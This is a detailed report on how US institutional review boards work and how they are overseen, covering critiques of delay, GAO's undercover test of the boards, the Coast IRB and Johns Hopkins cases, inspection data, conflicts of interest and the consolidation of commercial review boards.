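Members can face disapproval and pressure for using this power. Gray and colleagues found that researchers and others thought less of boards that more often asked for additional information or changed protocols. One of Klitzman's interviewees said that researchers gave her board less trouble because its chair also headed the department. Other boards described researchers complaining to the institution's leaders, who then pressured the board or sent protocols to a commercial one. These reactions give members reasons to avoid refusing a protocol, though they don't overrule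 a refusal.

Klitzman points out that researchers have no established way to appeal an IRB's decision outside the institution. He proposes letting an independent body, such as another IRB, hear appeals. That would preserve the board's authority better than an appeal to the university's management.

### The case that boards obstruct harmless research

In *The Censor's Hand*, the legal scholar Carl Schneider makes the opposite charge, that IRBs delay and distort research that would have hurt nobody. The strongest version of the argument is that boards have a lopsided incentive. If a board approves a study and a volunteer dies, the board may face investigators and reporters. If it holds up a study that would have led to a better treatment, the patients who die in the meantime will never know that the board played a part. Such a board will be too cautious even if all its members are sensible,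 and its caution delays every study it reviews, including the great majority that are safe.

If a hypothetical trial leads to a treatment that saves 100 lives a year, a 44-day delay would mean about 12 more deaths. Most trials don't lead to such a treatment. If one in 100 does, the expected loss is about 0.12 lives per trial, and review would have to prevent roughly one death in every eight trials to make up for it. The result depends entirely on these assumptions, but it shows why Schneider's side considers delay more than a nuisance.

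Full-board review takes about 44 days on average at university IRBs and 25 at government ones, according to a RAND survey cited by GAO, *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics Prior to the 2019 Implementation* (Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues, 2019). In another sample, 125 protocols took a median of 64 days from submission to approval, according to Relias Media's *Study analyzes impact of investigator attendance on IRB review efficiency*. Each protocol went through an average of 1.8 meetings and 5.6 letters or emails between board and researcher.

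In the social sciences, the way review distorts research may matter more than the delay it causes. The American Association of University Professors concludes in *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research* that boards too often apply the standards of clinical research to work that is nothing like it. Federal rules exempted research on public officials from review, but Cleary's survey of political scientists found that some institutions removed the exemption, or let researchers ask officials only about their official duties. These restrictions seem to protect only the officials. Yet only three of the 29 departments that answered the question reported significant problems with their IRB, so such cases may have been uncommon.

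The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says researchers are "captive users" of their own institution's board. It would let more of them use independent boards, which compete on speed. Competition would probably shorten the wait, but it would also give boards more commercial reason to be lenient.

The complaint that boards delay research is weaker if something else would have held up the study anyway. One chair told Klitzman that his hospital had started using a commercial board to save time, but he doubted studies were starting any sooner, because of budgets and disputes over who would pay for injuries. Researchers also cause some of the delay. Relias Media's *Quality Improvement Project Reveals Reasons for Long IRB Approval Process* describes an analysis of 33 protocols that needed at least two full-board reviews. Inadequate descriptions in the protocols accounted for most of the delay,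 but the boards were also partly at fault, because some reviewers raised problems on the second or third round that they had missed on the first.

Delays can also be reduced. The USC Human Research Protection Program's *HRPP Five Year Analysis* (2024) reports that the time from submission to approval fell by an average of 23% over five years. Staff grew from 17 to 23 in the same period, so the university seems to have paid for at least part of the improvement.

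### Close editing and light scrutiny

A board can be guilty of both rubber-stamping and obstruction if it is strict about one part of a protocol and lax about another. The recorded meetings fit that description rather well, since boards pressed hard on consent and often passed over risk and benefit.

Goldman and Katz found the same pattern in a 1982 experiment, in which they gave 22 university IRBs three protocols with serious ethical problems, flawed designs and incomplete consent forms. The boards fairly consistently objected to the consent forms, though they didn't agree on what was wrong with them. A substantial number approved the flawed designs. The chair of one participating board replied that judging scientific design was not an IRB's job. On that view, approving the flawed designs was not a failure of review. Chlebowski's board did consider design, and deferred some protocols because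 it could not weigh the risk of a study that was unlikely to answer its research question. Boards are still inconsistent about judging design, according to a study by Wilkes and colleagues reported in *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Kusterbeck, 2025).

Gray and colleagues compared consent forms before and after boards revised them, and found no significant difference in how readable or complete they were on average. The forms are from the 1970s, and modern boards may do better. If they do not, volunteers gain little from the editing of consent forms, which takes up most of the board's attention.

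In *Regulating Human Research* (2020), the sociologist Sarah Babb describes a change that helps to explain this pattern. IRBs moved from peer review, in which researchers judged one another's plans, to what she calls a compliance bureaucracy, in which professional staff make sure the institution can show it followed the rules. Consent forms suit this kind of work because staff can check them against a template, non-scientists can improve the wording, and inspectors can see afterwards whether a required paragraph is there. There is no template for judging whether a drug's risks are worth taking, and if a board never considered the question, it would not be obvious from the file.

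Compliance work is not necessarily worse than peer judgement. Researchers' peers ran the boards of 1969, and a third of those boards had never changed anything. Members who fear an inspection at least have some reason to read the protocol. Staff can also free the board for harder questions. Lidz suggests letting them handle matters such as privacy under the chair's supervision, while the chair keeps a checklist so that the committee can't finish without discussing risk. The checklist would apply a compliance office's habits to the criterion that boards most need to discuss.

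### Whether review made anyone safer

Someone who watches a meeting can record whether the members discussed risk, but not what would have happened to the volunteers without the meeting. If a board lowers a dose and nobody falls ill, the lower dose may have prevented harm, or the original dose may have been safe. Abbott and Grady searched for every empirical study of American IRBs and found 43, which mostly concern how boards are organised and how much they vary. The University of Pennsylvania, which hosts the ethics oversight research group AEREO, cites the same difficulty as one reason the burdens of review are well studied and the benefits hardly at all. The federal agencies have not agreed on a measure of effectiveness either.

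Opinions about review boards are a poor substitute for observing their meetings. In Gray's survey, at least 96% of researchers and of board members agreed that review had protected people at least to some extent, but almost half of the behavioural researchers and 43% of the biomedical researchers said that boards made judgements they weren't qualified to make.

The best attempt to count actual harm comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs. *Protecting human subjects participating in research* (Tsan and Puglisi, 2023) used audits from 107 of the department's research facilities to count injuries that were serious, unexpected and probably caused by the research. These fell from 1.19 per 100 audited protocols in 2010 to 0.37 in 2021. There were only four such deaths in 11 years of audits. Tsan and Puglisi conclude that the department's protections appear to be effective.

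Their data give that conclusion only limited support. The decline was uneven, with rates back above one per 100 in 2015 and 2018, and it could have had many causes besides the boards, such as safer drugs or a different mix of studies. The IRBs also decided which injuries were unexpected and related to the research, so the evidence of their success depends on their own judgments. The measure also leaves out injuries that the protocol had predicted. If a board approved a needlessly dangerous trial whose consent form fully disclosed the risks, the resulting injuries would not count against the board. The recorded meetings give more reason to fear this mistake than any other.

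A trial that randomly assigned studies to review or no review would settle the matter. Tsan and Puglisi explain that nobody can run one because the Common Rule forbids starting covered research without approval, researchers have no accepted measure of protection, and withholding all oversight might itself be unethical. They think researchers could instead compare past studies that had review with similar ones that did not, but only on a national scale and at great expense.

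## Undercover tests, inspections and shutdowns

In 2008, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote a deliberately flawed protocol and sent it to review boards without telling them it was a test. They also invented a review board and asked the government to recognise it. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009) reported the results to Congress. The test was small, but it presented real boards with a known flaw, which studies that compare boards' verdicts or record their meetings seldom do.

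### A fictitious device and a fictitious board

The investigators invented a company and a device that surgeons would implant in women after an operation to help them heal. The device matched several of FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices. The protocol was vague in places and contained no evidence that the device was safe. GAO sent the protocol to three independent boards, which it chose because they asked for less initial paperwork than others.

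One board approved the study unanimously after asking the company to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level. The board recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". The company had falsely told the board that FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk further, though a search of FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance. It did not ask to see the animal tests mentioned in the protocol.

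The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators, who had no medical expertise, withdrew. One board wanted the results of the animal tests, and its manager worried that the device would cause infections. A member of the other board called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged medical licence and CV.

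All three boards had the same kind of information, nearly all of it written by the applicant. The board that gave approval took the applicant's word on the most important points, while the other two asked for proof of at least some of them. The approving board's only demand concerned the consent form, and the boards that Lidz's team recorded also put most of their effort into consent forms.

Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are. With one approval in three, the 95% confidence interval for the share of boards that would approve runs from about 1% to 91%, and that doesn't account for how GAO picked the boards. The test is better evidence about board shopping, because a sponsor willing to try all three boards would have got its approval, and the approving board might never have learned that staff at another considered the protocol "junk".

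The fictitious review board's only address was a mailbox. GAO registered it with HHS through an online form and advertised "Fast Approval!". Five real companies enquired. A sixth sent a protocol and asked the board to approve a new clinic for ongoing trials of invasive surgery. Those trials were privately funded and involved no product that FDA regulates, so the board could have approved the clinic without registering with any federal agency. The fictitious device company named the board as its reviewer in an assurance, a written promise to follow the Common Rule, and HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) approved it.

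HHS officials told GAO that three OHRP employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month without checking whether the information was true. The officials thought such checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because an impostor would probably be discovered when applying for a grant. GAO did not test that claim. An assurance can also help an impostor who never applies for a grant. Staff at one of the boards that turned the device down said the assurance number had made the company look credible. According to GAO, OHRP has since warned on its website that neither a registration nor an assurance means it has evaluated a board's competence.

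### The end of Coast IRB

Coast IRB, a company in Colorado Springs, approved the device. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) lists the violations, including the board's failure to determine whether the risks were as low as possible or reasonable in relation to the benefits. Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or allow new subjects into existing ones, though subjects already enrolled could continue. It was then overseeing about 300 studies run by some 3,000 investigators. FDA said it had no specific knowledge of poor protection in any of Coast's other studies.

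FDA Law Blog's *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* reports that several of Coast's large customers left and that it decided to shut down. FDA had not ordered it to close, but the restrictions made Coast a bad choice even for clients who had liked its speed, because a sponsor loses money every week that its trial can't enrol patients.

Coast's refusal rate would not have revealed that its reviews were lax. It had rejected one of 356 proposals in five years, according to data presented at the congressional hearing, but Chlebowski's teaching hospital had formally disapproved none of 168.

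FDA had sanctioned Coast once before. *FDA briefly suspends IRB's ability to do expedited reviews* (2008) reports that the board considered a recruitment advertisement for an early-stage drug trial at three meetings and finally rejected it as coercive. Coast's chief executive then appointed a new member and instructed him to review the advertisement alone, and it was approved. FDA objected that the new member lacked the necessary experience, that the chair had not chosen him, and that the advertisement did not qualify for expedited review. It barred Coast from conducting expedited reviews for a little over two months, until the company had changed its procedures.

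The chief executive had gotten around the rule against overruling a refusal by using his power to choose the board's members. FDA discovered this in a 2007 inspection, which shows that inspections can catch this kind of evasion, and a modest penalty was enough to get the procedure rewritten. The undercover test exposed a different weakness. The full board met to review GAO's device, voted and kept minutes, but still approved a study that two other boards found alarming.

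### What inspectors count

FDA and OHRP check boards mainly by inspecting them. GAO compiled both agencies' records for the fiscal years 2010 to 2021.

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | 133 | 7 |
| Share done for cause, such as a complaint | 8% | 67% |
| Inspectors per visit | One or more | 8 to 10 |
| Protocols examined per visit | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
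| Adverse findings | Official action in 4% of inspections | Noncompliance by the IRB in 52% of routine inspections |
| Boards or institutions restricted | 8 | 0 |

OHRP's 52% and FDA's 4% count different things, so they do not show that OHRP's boards are 13 times worse than FDA's. FDA sorts its results into three classes, and the 4% counts only the most serious. The other 96% includes inspections that found objectionable practices too minor for regulatory action, whereas OHRP's 52% includes any breach of the rules by the board. OHRP's larger teams also read more files and sit in on board meetings, so they have more chances to find problems. University boards accounted for 88% of OHRP's inspections, while FDA went most often to hospitals and health care organisations. OHRP also completed only 29 routine inspections in the 12 years, so its 52% represents about 15 of them.

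Both figures are also poor measures of how serious boards' failures are. FDA's formal letters most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. OHRP's findings included some faults closer to the purpose of review, such as approving research without enough information about the risks. In two inspections finished in 2022, OHRP issued its letters about five years after opening the cases and recorded no noncompliance because the institutions had already fixed the problems.

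Each year, FDA inspected roughly 13% of the organisations it oversees, or each one about every eight years on average. OHRP oversees boards at 1,641 organisations and made 29 routine inspections in 12 years. At that rate, the average organisation would wait nearly 700 years for a visit. Large research universities can expect one sooner because OHRP considers how much research an organisation does, but a small college's board has little reason to expect one at all. OHRP officials say their visits are more thorough than FDA's and that the two agencies complement each other.

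The data that the agencies use to choose which boards to inspect are also unreliable. Each board reports how many active protocols it has, and OHRP does not check the numbers. GAO found 96 organisations that had submitted the same count for each of their boards. One of them had added up the protocols of its eight boards and reported the total for each, so it appeared to have eight times as much research as it did.

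Inspections used to be more common. FDA made 336 routine visits to boards in fiscal 1999, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000), and GAO counts 98 in fiscal 2019, the last full year before the pandemic. FDA combined some inspections in 2019 so that each covered more kinds of product, which may explain a little of the decline. A 2017 Inspector General's report, which GAO cites, found that OHRP's for-cause inspections also declined between 2000 and 2015. OHRP increasingly wrote to institutions about complaints instead of visiting them.

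### A measure that nobody has found

An inspector can establish that a board had a quorum, but GAO found that neither agency had assessed whether boards protected the people in studies. In 1998 the Inspector General had urged regular evaluations of boards' performance, and a presidential commission made a similar recommendation in 2011.

GAO accepts that a board's effect is hard to isolate, because the sponsor, the investigator and the hospital also affect what happens to a volunteer. When the agencies revised the Common Rule, they considered a central database of the medical problems that subjects suffer, which might have allowed comparisons between boards. Commenters doubted that the figures would be valid, and the final rule left the database out.

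After GAO's audit, OHRP asked its advisory committee, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), how to measure the effectiveness of review boards. SACHRP (2023) recommended relying for now on inspections, accreditation and training, with more funding for them, but acknowledged that these are only proxies for effectiveness. It also asked for grants to study how to measure effectiveness. Its definition of a good board includes trained members, careful deliberation and reviews that are not too burdensome, but a board could meet most of that definition and still miss information that would have prevented a volunteer's death.

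By December 2025, GAO had closed only one of its four recommendations, which asked the agencies to hold meetings on ways to measure boards' effectiveness. The agencies held the meetings but adopted no new measure. GAO considers two other recommendations partly addressed. OHRP is revising its registration form to get more accurate protocol counts, and FDA has reviewed how many boards it needs to inspect. FDA calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what it can do. It plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years and to set no timetable for the rest. The fourth recommendation, that OHRP assess each year whether it inspects enough boards, remains open. HHS told GAO that staff reductions at OHRP had slowed its work on the registry and would also affect the assessment. At the time of the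 2023 audit, OHRP had about 21 employees, only three or four of them working on compliance.

GAO's list of possible measures includes mock protocols, which would make its undercover test routine. This seems the most promising idea, because the tester knows in advance what a competent board should notice and doesn't have to wait for anyone to be hurt. If a regulator sent a flawed protocol to 100 randomly chosen boards each year, it could estimate the share that approve it to within about 10 percentage points. FDA averages more inspections than that each year. But one protocol would reveal little about any single board, and boards would spend time on studies that nobody intended to run. The tests would also cover only the hazards that the testers had thought of.

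### Johns Hopkins in July 2001

Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered for a federally funded study at Johns Hopkins of how deep breaths relax the airways. She inhaled the chemical hexamethonium and died. OHRP sent five staff to the university for three days, with three outside experts and an FDA representative. It set out its findings in a letter to Hopkins on 19 July 2001 (OHRP, 2001).

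Neither the investigators nor the IRB had found the published reports linking hexamethonium to lung damage, though a routine database search would have turned them up. The FDA had never approved the drug for inhalation. The board had not asked for animal data on inhaled hexamethonium, and it had too little information about the drug's safety in people or the source and purity of the supply. The investigators had bought the drug from a chemical company, and its label restricted it to laboratory use. The consent form called it a "medication" and did not mention possible lung damage. Hopkins's own inquiry agreed that the board should not have approved the form and had no adequate basis for confidence that the drug was safe.

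Some of the failures were the investigators' alone. They changed the solution and the inhaling apparatus without asking the board. The first volunteer coughed and was short of breath for eight days, and they gave the drug to others before the symptoms had gone. They also did not report the symptoms promptly, and a board can't suspend a study over a problem it hasn't been told about.

OHRP found that the full board had never discussed the hexamethonium protocol at a meeting, and that most new protocols at Hopkins that needed full review did not get it, because a subcommittee had in effect already decided. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. OHRP thought the board members were sincerely committed, but it suspected that the school had too few boards and staff for the amount of research it did.

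Hopkins disputed this finding and said that its screening before meetings caught all the relevant issues. In a second letter, OHRP (2001) was not persuaded and explained why the fault had lasted. OHRP had written to Hopkins about its reviews in October 2000, and Hopkins had replied with a report in December. Neither that report nor the university's written policies showed that the boards were skipping full review. OHRP found out only by visiting, interviewing members and listening to tapes of meetings. An earlier visit might have uncovered the problem before Roche took part in the study.

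The suspension covered federally supported research on people at the medical school and six related institutions. It affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants, according to a Baltimore Sun report summarised in California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. Investigators could not enrol anyone new without OHRP's permission, but people already in a study could continue if that was in their best interests. Hopkins called the action "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous", according to News On 6's *Johns Hopkins' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death*. Its dean said patients needed the therapies.

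OHRP lifted the suspension after three days, though not for every study. Low-risk research with a proper expedited approval could resume at once. Riskier research could resume only if minutes from the past year showed that a full board had discussed it individually and voted for it. Everything else had to wait for a new review. Since OHRP had just found that most protocols were never discussed at a meeting, many of the riskier studies must have stayed suspended longer.

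Hopkins agreed to add a third board at its medical campus and to train all board members and staff. It had to send OHRP monthly reports with the minutes of its meetings. In reply to the first report, OHRP acknowledged that Hopkins had begun substantive corrections, so the suspension quickly changed how the boards worked. It is less clear whether the new boards would have searched for the reports on hexamethonium, since members can meet, discuss a protocol and vote on it without looking anything up.

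### How boards respond to rare, severe sanctions

Hopkins was one of several institutions where the government shut down research in those years. OHRP's predecessor had inspected only one institution on site between April 1997 and May 1998. Over the next 22 months it visited ten, reviewed documents from more than 140 others, and made seven suspend some or all of their federally funded research. The HHS Office of Inspector General credited these cases with a "sentinel effect", meaning each one put other institutions on guard. Attendance at the main conference for review boards rose from about 900 to 1,300 in a year, and some of the investigated institutions gave their boards more resources. The Inspector General could not determine how far the research community as a whole had responded.

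Hopkins is evidence that the effect was limited. By the summer of 2001, the suspensions had been in the news for two years and Hopkins had received a warning letter, but its boards still didn't discuss most protocols. Its leaders may have believed that their screening was good enough. Fear of punishment does little to correct a board that thinks it is already complying, and nobody had told Hopkins otherwise because OHRP hadn't yet looked closely.

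A sentinel effect also wears off if the sanctions stop. Between 2010 and 2021, FDA restricted eight of the nearly 1,500 boards it oversees, or about one in 2,200 each year, and OHRP restricted none. With so few cases, a board's members are unlikely to know anyone whose institution has been restricted. The low numbers could mean that boards have improved, and OHRP officials told GAO that recent routine inspections had found no major systemic problems. But GAO points out that it is unclear whether OHRP finds few problems because it inspects so few boards.

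Severe sanctions are rare partly because they hurt bystanders. When OHRP shuts down a university's research, patients may lose access to experimental treatment, and thousands of researchers who did nothing wrong have to stop work. For this reason, OHRP made exceptions for people already enrolled at Hopkins, and FDA did the same for Coast's subjects. A university can reasonably guess that the government will not keep its research shut down for long.

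OHRP has also held back when its findings were contentious. In 2011 it began investigating SUPPORT, a trial of oxygen levels for premature babies led by the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Two years later it concluded that the board had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death for babies given less oxygen. It began compliance actions but put them on hold until it could issue guidance on what counts as a foreseeable risk. It published a draft in 2014 and, by GAO's account, had still not finished it in January 2023. Hopkins had sent OHRP a corrective plan two days after the suspension, but the Birmingham dispute was about the board's judgement of risk, where OHRP could not readily point to a clear standard.

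This difference affects what boards worry about. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a policy brief from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, calls inspection a "box-checking exercise" that a board can pass while approving unreasonably risky studies. If inspectors mostly cite missing minutes and procedures, a sensible administrator will spend any extra money on those. That money isn't wasted, since the absence of minutes at Hopkins was a sign that proper meetings weren't taking place. But better records would not have stopped Coast from approving the fictitious device.

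A shutdown after a volunteer's death also adds to boards' lopsided incentive to be cautious. That caution is useful when a board asks for animal data, but a nuisance when it demands a fourth revision of a questionnaire. One clear advantage of the threat is that it reaches the people who pay for the board. A dean who could lose 2,400 studies has a good reason to fund another board and to resist a powerful professor who wants to bypass review.

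Smaller, more frequent penalties would probably do more to keep boards careful. FDA's restriction on Coast's expedited reviews put no patients at risk, and the company responded with new rules within six weeks. For such penalties to address poor judgement as well as procedural failures, inspectors would have to test judgement, for instance with mock protocols, and visit far more often than OHRP does.

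Visiting boards more often would still not reliably find research that no board has seen. FDA's inspectors sample protocols from a board's own files, which don't include studies that skipped review. FDA may also notice such a study when a company applies to sell a drug, because the agency then generally inspects the investigators who ran the trials. OHRP interviews researchers when it visits an institution, but it visits very few. Neither agency would normally be looking for a privately funded surgical trial like the one that the real company sent to GAO's imaginary board.

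## Surveys, market data and cases on conflicts of interest

A review board may have reasons to approve a study that are unrelated to the study's safety. A board member has a conflict of interest if, for example, the drug's maker pays them as a consultant. There is an organisational conflict when the organisation that runs the board stands to gain. For example, a hospital earns money from the trials it hosts, and a company that sells reviews wants its clients to come back.

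According to GAO, a federal rule keeps board members with conflicts of interest out of a review, but no equivalent rule covers organisations. HHS guidance from 2004 tells institutions to consider ways of managing financial conflicts but does not require them to adopt any. A hospital that employs most of a board's members also cannot recuse itself as easily as a single member can.

In practice the two kinds of conflict overlap. Klitzman's (2011) *Members of the Same Club*, which draws on the same 46 interviews as his study of boards' power, describes "indirect financial" conflicts, in which members gain nothing themselves but their colleagues or institution would. For example, a professor who votes on a large trial in her own department may own no shares but know that the trial would pay her colleagues' salaries.

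### Members who voted anyway

Researchers have twice surveyed members of academic review boards about their ties to industry, such as consulting, paid speaking or royalties. *Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (2006) reports the 2005 survey. Eric Campbell of Harvard Medical School led the second survey, in 2014, which GAO cites and 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news service, summarised.

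| | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Members sampled | 893 at 100 institutions | 1,016 at 115 institutions |
| Response rate | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Had ties to industry | 37.2% | 32.1% |
| Thought a colleague had not properly disclosed a tie | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Felt pressure from their institution to approve a protocol | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| Members with a conflict who did not always disclose it | 45% | 20% |
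| Members with a conflict who voted on the protocol | 35% | 25% |

The 2006 paper's own figures for industry ties and nondisclosure are slightly lower than those in the table, at 36% and 42%.

Disclosure clearly improved, but it is harder to tell whether voting did. Campbell's team found no statistically significant change, but few members are in a position to vote improperly. In 2005 only 62 voting members reported a conflict. Of these, 22 had at least occasionally voted on a protocol in which they had a conflict, including 12 who said they always did. If the 2014 survey found about as many conflicted members, the fall in the share who voted, from 35% to 25%, could easily be chance, but it could also be a real improvement that the survey was too small to confirm.

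Those 22 members were about 4% of the people who answered the question. If each member had a 4% chance of casting such a vote in a given year, nearly half of all 15-member boards would have at least one member who did so.

Boards nearly always vote unanimously, so one improper vote will seldom change the result. A member with a conflict probably has more influence during the discussion. In 2014, 32% of members with a conflict did not always leave the room while the board considered the protocol. A member who consults for a company is also likely to know more about its product than anyone else on the board, and Stark found that the outcome often depended on whom the members accepted as the expert.

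Most of the members surveyed in 2005 thought colleagues with industry experience helped review industry's protocols. Asked whether a colleague's ties had ever inappropriately affected a decision, 85.5% said never, and fewer than 3% said sometimes or often. These answers are only slightly reassuring, because members may not be able to tell an expert's biased argument from a good one.

A conflict can also lead a member to oppose a good study. The 2005 survey counted ties to the sponsor's competitors as well as to the sponsor, and a consultant to a rival company might want a trial delayed. Klitzman likewise found that members may want to help an investigator or may be competing with one.

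In *IRBs have improved polices regarding COIs, but some problems remain* (2015), Campbell suggests fairly innocent explanations for the improper votes, such as members not knowing the rules or boards needing a quorum. Nearly a third of the members in his survey did not know whether their board had a conflict-of-interest policy. The rules can also be unclear in a particular case. Universities generally expect a member who consults for a company's cardiac division to disclose that tie when reviewing a protocol from its obstetrics division, but the member could honestly think it irrelevant. Klitzman found that members often decide for themselves whether to withdraw.

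Boards have become stricter about asking members to disclose conflicts of interest. The Harvard Gazette (2009) reported on a study by researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, which found that many boards did not require members to disclose industry ties. Of the 11 boards that GAO later examined, nine required members to disclose potential conflicts when appointed, six had them update their disclosures, and ten reminded members at the start of meetings to withdraw if they had a conflict. GAO chose those boards itself, so they may not be typical.

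Nearly all of these measures rely on members to disclose their own conflicts. Only one of GAO's boards said it checked its physicians against Open Payments, a public register of what drug and device companies pay doctors. It is odd that more boards do not do this, since the check seems easy and would catch some of the doctors who forget or conceal a payment.

The surveys also rely on self-reports. About a third of those sampled did not reply, and those who did may have been reluctant to admit breaking federal rules, so the true rate of improper voting could be higher. Both surveys covered only medical schools and teaching hospitals, so they provide no data on members of commercial boards.

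### Firewalls and what they leave in place

Ten of the 11 boards GAO reviewed had procedures for handling organisational conflicts, although no federal rule required them. Many of these procedures were firewalls, which separate the people who review studies from the people who bring in money. The last column of the table is an assessment of what each measure leaves unsolved.

| Source of the conflict | What some boards do | What remains |
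|---|---|---|
| An independent board earns fees from reviews | Members may not own shares in the company, and sales staff may not attend meetings | Members know that clients can leave |
| The same company sells other services to the client | Board members and staff have restricted contact with staff who provide those services | The company's executives are responsible for both |
| The board's investors also invest in drug or device companies | Investors cannot see the protocols | The company still has to please its owners |
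| A university or hospital earns money from research | Officials who raise research money may not sit on the board, and an outside member must attend every meeting | Most members may still be employees |
| A university or hospital has a financial stake in the sponsor | A conflicts office reviews the stake and may send the study to an outside board | The institution decides which stakes matter |
| Senior officials have ties to the sponsor | Officials must disclose their ties and may not directly hold shares in the sponsor | Someone has to check the disclosures |

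These measures sensibly keep sales staff from telling board members how much a client is worth, and keep vice presidents for research from casting votes that benefit their own budgets. But they don't remove the organisation's own stake in the decision. Some experts GAO interviewed said there was a lack of evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions or safer studies.

None of GAO's examples directly limits management's power to choose the board's members. Coast's chief executive needed only that power to get a rejected advertisement approved. Fixed terms, or appointment by someone outside the business, would address this weakness more directly than a rule about who may attend meetings.

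### The university's stake

An affiliated board doesn't depend on a client's fee, but its members work for an institution that may badly want the study. In the 2014 survey, which provides the best measure of the resulting pressure, one member in ten said they had felt pressure from their institution to approve a protocol, down from nearly one in five in 2005. At those rates, a board of 15 would have had one or two such members on average in 2014 and about three in 2005.

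Members can feel pressure and resist it, and the survey didn't establish how many gave way. The rule against overruling a board's refusal helps those who resist, but helps less with subtler pressure, such as a dean remarking that the board has become slow. It isn't clear why the figure fell from 18.6% to 10.0%, but a real drop of that size would suggest that an affiliated board's conflict of interest can lessen while the board stays affiliated.

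Some universities send a study to an outside board when they hold a stake in its sponsor. This removes the university's employees from the decision, but it replaces one organisational conflict with another, because the outside board may well charge for its reviews and hope for more of the university's business. Using an outside board is often still worthwhile, because a university with shares in a start-up could gain far more from one trial than a review company would from one fee.

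### How two companies came to dominate

The earliest independent board dates from 1968. Demand for these boards grew after 1981, when FDA began to require review for drug research that doctors conducted outside institutions, for example in private offices. Drug companies were also paying for more trials, and by about 1989 their spending on clinical trials exceeded NIH's total budget. They wanted quick reviews, which independent boards could provide.

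Regulators later made outside review easier to use. In 2006, FDA recommended that multi-site trials use a single board. OHRP then made clear that an institution would not be liable for an outside board's breaches of the Common Rule. When most federally supported multi-site studies were required to use a single board, independent boards already had experience working with many sites at once.

According to GAO, independent boards reviewed 25% of investigational-drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards, which had 42%. The pandemic may have exaggerated the last part of this rise, because universities and hospitals cut back on other research. The figures also come from forms that investigators submit voluntarily, and they leave out medical devices. Still, independent boards had already reached 41% in 2020, and GAO found much the same trend when it weighted each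 drug application equally.

Independent review boards make up only about 2% of the boards in the United States. In 2021 two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed, or about 44% of all investigational-drug research in GAO's data.

Private equity firms typically buy companies, combine them and sell the result at a profit. WCG began in 2012 with the merger of Western IRB and Copernicus Group, and has since bought four more boards. Advarra began in 2017 with the merger of Chesapeake and Schulman, which had already bought six boards between them, and has since bought three more. In total, the two companies combined 17 formerly separate boards.

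Blackstone, a private equity firm, and CPP Investments, which manages Canadian pension money, agreed to take a majority stake in Advarra, while its earlier owners, Genstar Capital and Linden Capital Partners, kept significant holdings, according to CPP Investments' *Investment will support next growth phase in Advarra’s journey*. Blackstone invested through a fund strategy meant to hold companies for longer than private equity usually does. A longer-term owner should care more about the review board's reputation in ten years, though it still wants a return.

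More recent figures for the two companies' market share are hard to find. Arnold Ventures and the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group, both still rely on the 2021 figures, which give little indication of whether independent boards kept their lead once university research recovered from the pandemic.

### When the reviewer sells other services

Both companies now do much more than review protocols. WCG (2026) lists statistical analysis, patient recruitment, investigator training, safety reporting and trial management among its services, alongside its IRBs and IBCs. After buying The Contract Network, WCG advertised a single platform that covers trial design, site selection, enrolment, ethical review and contracts.

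Advarra has gone in a similar direction. In March 2026 it partnered with Icon, a large company that runs trials for drugmakers. Under the deal, Advarra will provide access to an AI platform that uses information from its review-board and trial systems to improve protocol design, according to Fierce Biotech's *Icon, Advarra partnership aims to optimize trials, expand access*. Better-designed protocols also benefit volunteers, but if Advarra's board reviews a protocol that Advarra's software helped design, the board may be slow to find fault with it.

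A board that sells other services also has more business to lose when it refuses a protocol, because an annoyed client could take its recruitment and statistics contracts elsewhere along with its reviews. But WCG and Advarra might be better able to absorb the loss than a small board with three clients, so it isn't obvious which kind of board would be more willing to refuse.

A New York Times investigation in October 2025, republished by Swissinfo, found that both companies had close corporate relationships with drugmakers. For example, Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, repeatedly chose WCG, which Novo's corporate parent partly owned, to oversee its trials, according to a summary in GTMRx's *Private equity* (2025).

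A firewall that hides other companies' protocols from investors would not solve this problem, because the worry is about how WCG reviews Novo's own drugs. WCG's managers would know that refusing a Novo trial might displease both a large customer and one of their owners. That is a good reason for Novo to use another board, but the ownership tie alone does not show that WCG approved a trial it should have refused.

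In another case from a Times investigation, the newspaper reported in 2024 that an Advarra board had approved a study of the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi that contained a controversial secrecy clause. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project presents this as an example of private equity's influence. It may be, but university boards with no investors have also approved bad consent forms, as Johns Hopkins did in the hexamethonium study. Connecting the clause to Advarra's ownership would require evidence that a differently owned board would have refused it.

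### The argument over client payment

In the debate *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott argue that commercial boards have a fundamental conflict of interest. They point out that medical research has also become commercial. The share of clinical trials hosted in academic settings fell from 63% in 1994 to 26% in 2004, while most of the rest moved to companies that run trials under contract to drug and biotechnology firms. If those firms also pay for the ethical review, almost everyone involved in the trial has a commercial interest in it.

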